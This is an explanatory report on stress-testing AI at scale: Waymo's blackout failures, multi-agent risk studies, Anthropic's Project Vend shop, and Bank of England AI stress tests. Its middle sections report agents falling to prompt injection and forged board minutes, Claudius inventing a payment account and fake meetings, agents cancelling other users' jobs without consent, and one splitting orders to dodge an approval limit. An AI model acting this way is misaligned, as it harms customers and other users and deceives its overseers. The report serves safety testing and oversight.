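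Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in uncertain cases, a car may send a remote employee a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that these requests arrived in a spike. Staff fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and wrote that it was now refining them "to match our current scale".

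City officials described the effects in more detail at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages, some of which blocked emergency services. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

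Waymo eventually paused its service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* recounts that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal. It is unclear whether Waymo would have acted as soon without the call. A better plan would have set the trigger for a pause in advance, such as an average wait of more than two minutes for a remote answer. Rollback was also unusually hard because a company cannot just switch off a taxi at a junction, and the taxi had to drive away through streets where the traffic lights were also out.

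Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure". The 7,000 crossings support his view, although they do not show how long each crossing took.

### How a precaution became a bottleneck

The figures below are invented, but they show how the same precaution can work for a small fleet and fail for a large one. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once an hour. During the power cut, a third of the cars are in areas where the traffic lights are out, and each of these requests help once every six minutes of driving. A remote employee takes one minute to answer each request.

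| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60 | 900 |
| Remote staff | 5 | 20 |
| Requests staff can answer per minute | 5 | 20 |
| Requests per minute on an ordinary day | 1 | 15 |
| Requests per minute when the power fails | 4 | 60 |

The small company copes with the power cut because its five employees have little to do on other days. The large company also has enough staff for ordinary days. If requests arrive at random, an ordinary one would wait only a couple of seconds for an answer. But when the lights fail, its backlog grows by 40 cars a minute.

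It does not grow forever, since a car that is waiting sends no new requests. If *w* is the time in minutes from request to answer, the 300 cars in the dark area each send a request every 6 + *w* minutes and the other 600 every 60 + *w* minutes. The backlog levels off when staff can answer requests as fast as they arrive:

300/(6 + *w*) + 600/(60 + *w*) = 20

This gives a *w* of about 18 minutes, with around 370 cars stopped at once. About 140 of them would be in neighbourhoods where the lights still work, because all the cars share one queue.

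The cause is not size alone. If the large company had kept one employee for every 12 cars, its 75 employees could have handled all 60 requests a minute. But on an ordinary day 60 of them would have nothing to do, so a company under pressure to cut costs will probably let the ratio slip. The saving is reasonable as long as cars need help at different times. A power cut makes hundreds of them need it together, a common-cause failure in which every car works as designed. ("What a small trial cannot show" takes up the general problem of harms that appear only at scale.)

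An ordinary stress test could have revealed this problem. In the example, doubling the usual load, as European rules require trading firms to do in their tests, would have produced 30 requests a minute, already more than the staff could answer. Testing only the cars would not have revealed the problem, however many junctions they crossed with the traffic lights out.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At the March hearing the company said it could also send instructions directly to cars during a wide outage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the example, if each car in the dark area requested help only once an hour, the load would fall back to 15 requests a minute.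 Reducing requests is probably the right fix, but it removes a human check when the streets are most confusing, and a mistaken instruction to the whole fleet could affect hundreds of cars at once.

It also may not deal with cars that obstruct each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some Waymo cars were blocking others, and that staff may have to move particular cars first to clear a street. That is hard if the remote system handles each car separately.

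Offices and hospitals that use AI agents can run into the same problem. Suppose Temple Health's phone agent handles 600 calls an hour and passes 5 percent of them, or 30, to clerks. If an outbreak doubled the number of calls and made them harder, so that the agent passed on 25 percent, the clerks would get 300 calls an hour, ten times their usual load. A hospital that planned its staffing around the average share of calls passed on would have far too few clerks that day.

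### What fire and emergency services said

Pat Rabbitt, the San Francisco fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the March hearing that a Waymo had entered an area it was supposed to avoid and encroached on a fire scene, so a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. A Cruise taxi had earlier collided with a fire engine. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA.

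The April rules address several of these complaints. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds; the longest wait in December was more than 50 minutes. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The deadline applies only to the instruction, though, and a car stuck in gridlock may be unable to leave.

Another failure followed on 4 July 2026, when holiday crowds filled the city. Waymo cars idled in traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). The fixes for dark traffic lights would not have helped with flat batteries. Lurie asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, ABC7 San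 Francisco, 2026).

Koopman had made a similar proposal in December, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to get remote help.

California's two approvals were badly timed for regulators to use the evidence from the power cut. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut. Waymo then needed the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan. San Diego's public transport agency objected, citing the power cut and the danger that stalled cars would block its trams. Huneycutt replied for the CPUC that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and outside the scope of the review. CPUC staff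 did ask Waymo how it would protect riders and the public during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and procedures. The CPUC approved the plan on 14 August 2026.

Cities have little control over driverless taxis. The CPUC has refused them a veto to avoid a patchwork of local rules, which is a fair concern because taxis cross city boundaries all day. In 2025 a court upheld Waymo's original permit for paid rides in San Francisco, as Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains. But a city's fire department has to deal with the stalled cars, and the state could require the department's advice on emergency plans without giving the city a veto.

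### The record behind the expansion

The main argument for letting Waymo grow is that its cars seem to crash much less than people do. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* repeats the company's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles. The figures cover miles driven with no specialist at the wheel.

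Waymo has a strong interest in the result, but the advantage is so large that a fair amount of bias probably wouldn't explain all of it. The comparison is with human drivers as a whole, who include drunk teenagers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Many Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver, and the advantage over those drivers might be smaller. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so most of the record presumably comes from slower streets.

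Crash rates also leave out the harm that San Francisco's officials described. An ambulance that arrives six minutes late because of a stalled taxi does not count as a crash. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm such delays cause, and it may be small compared with the injuries avoided. The DMV's new data on stuck cars should help settle this if dispatchers also record how long each car delayed emergency crews.

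The 29 responses supporting Waymo's latest expansion came from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. They make a good case, because a blind person who can summon a car at any hour gains a lot of independence. This is a reason to keep expanding the service, with better emergency plans. The power cut and the stalled cars of 4 July don't justify taking every driverless taxi off the road.

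### Taking back the freeways

In November 2026 the DMV reversed only part of Waymo's release. The trouble had started in the spring, when Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled nearly 4,000 cars (the figure is from eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo's report to federal regulators described more than a dozen incursions. The company updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

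On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

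Three driverless cars in one closure are more worrying than three human drivers in three separate closures, because cars running the same software can share exactly the same blind spot, which human drivers rarely do. The incident also suggests that the July fix had not worked well enough, and that over three months of freeway service had given too little warning of the problem.

The response was more targeted than the one Cruise received in 2023. Waymo kept its service on surface streets, where it has the most experience, and can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Passengers lose some time but still get most of the benefit of the service.

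A separate check for each new type of road might have revealed the fault earlier. Before a company first carries passengers, it has to attest to 30 days of driving on public roads, but the CPUC has not required a new attestation when the company expands its operational design domain. Los Angeles's transport department asked for one whenever a company adds a new type of road, such as freeways. Waymo opposed this, arguing that a company already in operation has road experience. That argument is weak for freeways, where a car travelling at 65 miles an hour may come upon a closed lane full of workers.

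Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not published a pass mark. If the DMV wanted to rule out an incursion rate above one in 1,000 construction zones, the 3/*n* rule would require about 3,000 zones without an incursion. Waymo could run these tests with specialists ready to take the wheel, but the zones would have to differ in layout, lighting and signs, because repeated passes through the same zone would reveal almost nothing about how the cars would handle a new one.

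## Testing how agents behave together: simulated markets, agent teams and a small shop

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo cars that could each cross a junction without working traffic lights still blocked one another. AI agents in an office can fail in a similar way. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Each agent sees only part of the work, tends to accept what other agents tell it, and may behave differently as messages build up. The report covers only organisations that control all their own agents. Agents from rival companies might also try to mislead one another, which would make them harder to test.

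### Six ways a group of agents can fail

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes and give an invented business example of each.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents buy materials, book overtime and reserve trucks |
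| Communication failure | Agents use the same word differently | An engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable"; a publicity agent tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on one model share a blind spot | Five fraud-checking agents all miss the same new scam, and their agreement looks like confirmation |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt a confident colleague's error | Agents planning a product launch follow one agent's enthusiasm for social media and ignore trade shows |
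| Deficient theory of mind | Agents do not allow for what others know or will do | One agent orders a huge stock of old games consoles while another raises their price by 250 percent, and they stop selling |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue conflicting targets | A stock agent splits large orders into $9,999 purchases to get around a finance agent's $10,000 approval limit |

Testing the forecasting agent alone could show that it misreads charts. But the stock and finance agents each do well on their own targets, so testing them separately would find little wrong with either.

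Monoculture and conformity both lead agents to agree on a wrong answer, but they need different tests. To look for a shared blind spot, an organisation can give each agent the same cases separately. If five agents each miss 10 percent of frauds independently, all five will miss about one fraud in 100,000, but five copies of one model could all miss nearly one in ten. To look for conformity, the organisation can have one agent confidently state a wrong answer and count how many others adopt it.

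### How quickly the pairs multiply

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents make 10 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Testing each pair 30 times, to allow for varying responses, would take 300 runs for five agents and 36,750 for 50.

Even then, the tester could miss faults that involve three agents, and 50 agents can form 19,600 groups of three. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, suggests that people who analyse such systems may need help from AI.

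An organisation can reduce the number of links to 49 by having 49 agents communicate only through a manager agent. But agents that share a budget, a calendar or a folder of files can affect one another without exchanging messages, so testers also need to run the whole group together.

### Four stages, and what close supervision hides

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in four stages, each of which exposes people to a little more risk:

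1. **Simulation.** The agents work on simplified problems that require them to coordinate or make trade-offs.
2. **Test environment.** They face realistic conditions but have no contact with live systems. (Agents have sometimes escaped such environments, as "What a small trial cannot show" describes.)
3. **Pilot.** They do a limited amount of real work under extra controls and supervision.
4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** The organisation watches for known failures and gives people ways to report new ones.

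If one stage's results contradict those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before going further. The report sets no pass marks, so each organisation would have to choose its own.

It also warns that staff may supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, which can hide coordination faults. Suppose a hospital's agents make 1,000 hand-offs during a pilot and get 20 wrong, and staff quietly fix 18 of these. Patients experience only two errors, a rate of 0.2 percent. If the hospital relies on that figure and withdraws the supervisors, the rate will rise to 2 percent. The hospital should therefore count every correction as a failure and reduce supervision in steps.

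For simulations, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger if the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of five, a team that fails in 1 percent of simulated cases would get a planning estimate of 5 percent. This method doesn't work when the simulation produces no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. A tester could instead multiply the 3/*n* bound used for the Utah trial by the safety factor. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 percent, and the estimate is again 5 percent.

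### A market of buying and selling agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study what happens when both buyers and sellers use agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay.

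The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, so they knew the best purchase for each customer. They measured the benefit of a purchase as *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is the value of a suitable meal to the customer, set at twice the average price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. Suppose a customer requires live music and the meal costs $11 on average. A suitable meal for $10 brings a benefit of $12, while one for $8 at a restaurant without live music brings a loss of $8.

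The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When a perfect search gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, longer lists made the agents' choices worse. As the number of results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4.

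Every model was strongly biased toward the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when the agent was hiring contractors.

Accepting a decent first offer makes sense for one busy customer, but if every customer's agent does it, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from cooking better or charging less. How much customers lose depends on how much better the later offers are. In a related test of search rankings, the businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were also identical, customers lost nothing by taking the first one, and the experiment is better evidence that agents accept first offers than that doing so harms customers.

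A market operator could remove the advantage of arriving first by holding offers for a minute and then delivering them together in random order. This might work, because the stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

The researchers also let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and weaker and stronger prompt injections. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two of the small open models often sent every payment to the cheating business when it used prompt injection. Current models may do better, since the models tested are all more than a year old.

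Neither side of the market learned from experience. A real restaurant would notice that fast replies win orders and would start replying faster, and its competitors would follow. A static market cannot reproduce this adaptation or feedback loops like the one in the 2010 flash crash.

### Nine agents and a missed diagnosis

Agents can also do harm as a team when they share one goal and nobody is trying to cheat them. In a November study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model.

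The job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 synthetic patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. They asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

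No program could both catch 27 of the 28 cases and stay within a budget of $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even without a single unnecessary treatment. The $1,000 budget pays for treating only 14 people, so a program that stays within it must miss at least half the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

In the team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coders shared files but could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, so the team's programs missed 16 to 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus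 4.7, and five points or less for the two weakest models.

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. It had to avoid misinformation and attract many views, although the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An organisation therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another job, to predict how a team will behave.

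Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tried the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and attempted a fix. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

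That is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. They also gave the model that labelled the transcripts each program's results, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap.

The coders were following instructions when they stayed within their assigned parts, not simply being careless. An agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it sees fit could be dangerous. The most successful remedies gave one agent clear authority to make such changes. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

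| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| One coder leads on safety and may change any file | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Several ideas that a manager might try first did not reliably work. Having agents review one another's code made little difference, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not help either. Combining a lead with a specification was the most dependable approach, but in the news task it closed only about two-thirds of the gap. Another drawback is that a program that catches more sepsis usually treats more people.

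The study covers only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work there. Other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

### One shared resource, many users

The nine agents at least worked for the same client. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents could eventually deal with one another more often than people deal with each other or with agents. Many of those agents will work for different people who want the same appointment, budget or restaurant table.

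Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, a study from October, compared a single coordinator agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen family, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with agents that could message one another:

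| Shared resource | What counts as success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software fixes | Value of fixes released, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with medical facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

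In the computing scenarios, researchers' agents competed for a budget too small to cover all their jobs. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. OpenAI and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a tester who looked only at the group's total score would favour agents that interfere with other users' jobs.

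Letting agents message one another did not always help. In the clinic, four of the five models did at least as well when their agents had only shared patient notes and the calendar. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Stricter instructions, such as not to offer a waiting list in place of a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator reached 84.3 percent, apparently without those instructions.

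The fourth setting involved group meals and trips, in which one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 percent of the teams' completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent responsible for placing the order or booking. But that agent had the message in its context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, because it often acted before the message arrived.

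Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a software block that prevented checkout until the agent had read its messages, and the agents honoured the request in 73.1 percent of them. When only a lead agent could check out, they honoured it in 47.4 percent. Rerunning the cases without changes gave 45.5 percent, so most of that improvement can't be credited to the lead agent. A lead did help with the computing budget, where the agents needed someone to set priorities.

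Agents built on the same model can also crowd onto the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), travel times averaged 61 to 71 minutes in mixed groups of people and agents, but about 96 minutes in an all-agent group of the same size. In one set of runs in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), all the agents chose the same option every time after hearing of an earlier success. More capable agents won't necessarily avoid this: in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on how much of the resource there is for each agent, which an operator can often estimate before release.

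### An office shop run by Claude

These experiments mostly used invented people. In 2025 Anthropic tested an agent on real customers by putting Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, had already tested models on a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

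Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month and lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but customers talked it into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

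On 31 March, the shop's agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting that had never taken place. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered this behaviour.

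Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic added one agent to design merchandise and another, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and unprofitable weeks largely disappeared.

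Cash seems to have contributed little to this. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but it approved nearly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, which is the monoculture problem that Reid and colleagues describe. The safety leads in Srinivasan's experiment also shared a model with the agents they oversaw but still helped. Their task may have been easier, since they could test a program against a stated target, while Cash had to judge appeals for generosity.

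Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the chief executive did. Its quotes became higher, and the delivery times it promised became longer but more realistic. Each change's contribution is still hard to determine because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts.

### Seventy journalists

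By then, Anthropic's employees had also largely stopped trying to trick Claudius. In November 2025 the company let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both versions for three weeks. In an account republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern wrote that the first version followed the rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues were using it.

Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another made up a company rule that required Claudius to stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

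The second version, with Cash in charge, held out for a while. Then a reporter produced forged minutes saying the board had suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on, Cash eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

A pilot with the first handful of users would have wrongly suggested that the shop was ready for more users. Opening the channel brought in more attempts, more skilled attackers and longer conversations. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulated messages may have made Claudius lose track of its instructions. Journalists invited to test a shop are not typical customers, and Anthropic said that this model had fewer guardrails than the one it sells. But any shop may meet a fraudster, and one successful attempt can be enough. A hard block on sales below cost, like those on trading orders, would have protected the stock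 from the forged minutes.

### Checking simulations against live trials

In a simulation, researchers can change one thing at a time. Srinivasan and colleagues could repeat the same job with and without a safety lead, and they knew which patients had sepsis. They could also let agents make fatal mistakes without harming anyone. Some simulations take a lot of computation, however. One pass through 74 of Paliskara's scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

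The main weakness of a simulation is that it contains only what its designers put in. A live trial with real customers also exposes agents to situations that few designers would have thought of. In Anthropic's shop trial, Claudius and Cash were about to agree on a fixed price for a January onion purchase when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. But a live trial usually happens once, without a comparison group, and often nobody knows what the best possible result would have been. People also kept rescuing Claudius, so its profits partly reflect their help.

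Researchers can use a simulation to investigate something that happened in a live trial. The newsroom's single episode cannot show whether Cash failed to detect the forged board minutes because it ran on the same model as Claudius. To test this, researchers could replay the minutes 30 times in each of three simulated shops: one with no chief executive, one whose chief executive runs on the same model as Claudius, and one whose chief executive runs on a different model. If only the chief executive on the different model detected the forgery, the shared model would be a likely cause of Cash's failure.

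A live trial can also check a simulated result. A booking site could delay some offers by a few seconds at random and see whether agents choose by order of arrival or by price. A hospital could test for diffused responsibility by placing an obviously wrong record for an invented patient where several agents will read it, and counting how often any of them reports it. To check for unread messages, the hospital may need only its logs, if they record what each agent had read before it acted.

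An organisation could also use such comparisons to set the safety factor that Reid and colleagues recommend. If an agent team gets 1 percent of hand-offs wrong in simulation and 4 percent wrong in a pilot, counting errors that staff corrected, the factor for that simulation is four.

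## Bank supervisors and stress tests for AI

Simulations and pilots estimate how often agents fail, whereas British bank supervisors assume a failure has already happened and ask how long customers could manage before the harm became intolerable. Their operational resilience rules apply whatever the cause, including the failure of an AI agent or of the company that supplies its model.

### From an important service to a tested limit

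The rules come from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. They follow five steps:

1. **Identify important services.** A firm lists the services whose loss could seriously harm customers or threaten the financial system. A service is something a customer receives, such as the ability to send a payment. A fraud-checking agent is only one of the things that service depends on.
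2. **Map what each service needs.** This includes staff, procedures, technology, premises, data and outside suppliers.
3. **Set an impact tolerance.** Firms usually express it as a length of time.
4. **Test severe but plausible scenarios.** The firm checks whether it could stay within the tolerance.
5. **Fix what fails,** then test again.

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to review payments flagged as possible fraud. The bank receives 1,600 flagged payments an hour, and the agent clears most of them in seconds. The map shows that the agent runs on a rented model, which runs on a cloud provider's computers. If either supplier fails, staff can review 1,000 payments an hour by hand. The bank's impact tolerance is that no legitimate payment should wait more than four hours.

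If *a* payments arrive each hour and staff clear *s* of them, oldest first, then after *T* hours the oldest payment still waiting is *T*(1 − *s*/*a*) hours old. The bank reaches a tolerance of *L* hours when

*T* = *L*/(1 − *s*/*a*)

The ratio *s*/*a* is the bank's fallback capacity, here 62.5 percent. The bank could therefore cope with an outage of 10 hours and 40 minutes on an ordinary day, but only 5 hours and 49 minutes on a day with twice as many flagged payments. With no staff able to do the work, it could cope for four hours. If the model supplier promises to restore service within eight hours, the bank passes on an ordinary day but fails on the busy one.

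The bank could train more reviewers, or write a simple program that releases small payments to people the customer has paid before. If that program cleared half the flagged payments, staff could keep up with an ordinary day's volume indefinitely. It would also let some fraud through, so the bank would need a limit on fraud losses as well as on delay.

A bank can also make a late payment less harmful. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test of a retail payment system. The Bank found that firms needed to plan how to reduce the harm from delays, for example by offering credit, as well as how to send the money another way. A customer whose wages are delayed may be fine with a free overdraft until they arrive.

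Banks choose their own tolerances for disruption, and a bank that allowed itself three days of disruption would pass almost any test. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole financial system, therefore sets a separate impact tolerance for payments and settlement. The FPC revised that tolerance after the 2022 test.

### Why a well-capitalised bank can still fail the test

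The best-known bank stress tests are capital stress tests, which assess whether a bank can absorb losses and keep lending. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for their riskiness), giving it a capital ratio of 14 percent. If a recession cost it £5 billion and its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 9 percent, and supervisors would check whether that was enough.

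The Bank's 2025 exercise covered lenders including HSBC, Barclays and Santander. The Bank concluded that the banking system could keep supporting growth even if conditions were much worse than expected, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. But extra capital would not help the invented bank clear its queue of flagged payments that afternoon. Financial and operational failures can also occur together, as they did at Knight Capital.

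The Bank's newer exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, examines how banks, insurers and funds affect one another when they all react to the same shock. It is the closest of these tests to the problem of trading programs that amplify one another's selling.

### What MPs asked for and what the Bank did

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in finance (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). The committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as *critical third parties* by the end of the year, which would bring them under the supervisors' direct oversight.

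In a February answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026), the Treasury minister Lord Livermore described stress testing as a key tool that the Bank already uses. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI. She wrote that the Bank was studying economic scenarios, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries on simulations of AI traders that all sell at once. She also reported that the Treasury was still gathering evidence on suppliers and had not designated any.

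The Committee published the replies from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury together on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system* quotes the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, who thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but was perplexed by the Treasury's apparent inertia.

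By the end of November, the Bank was running or planning several exercises. The table draws on the Bank's page, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, and Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

| Exercise | What it examines | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
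| Industry simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Took place in October |
| 2026 operational stress test | Failure of a cloud provider or other supplier | Running since April; findings due in summer 2027 |
| Exercise for authorities | How they coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | Scheduled for December |
| 2027 operational stress test | Disruption involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models | Planned |
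| Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements | AI agents managing portfolios in simulated markets | Under way |
| Next system-wide scenario | AI is one of several options | Undecided |

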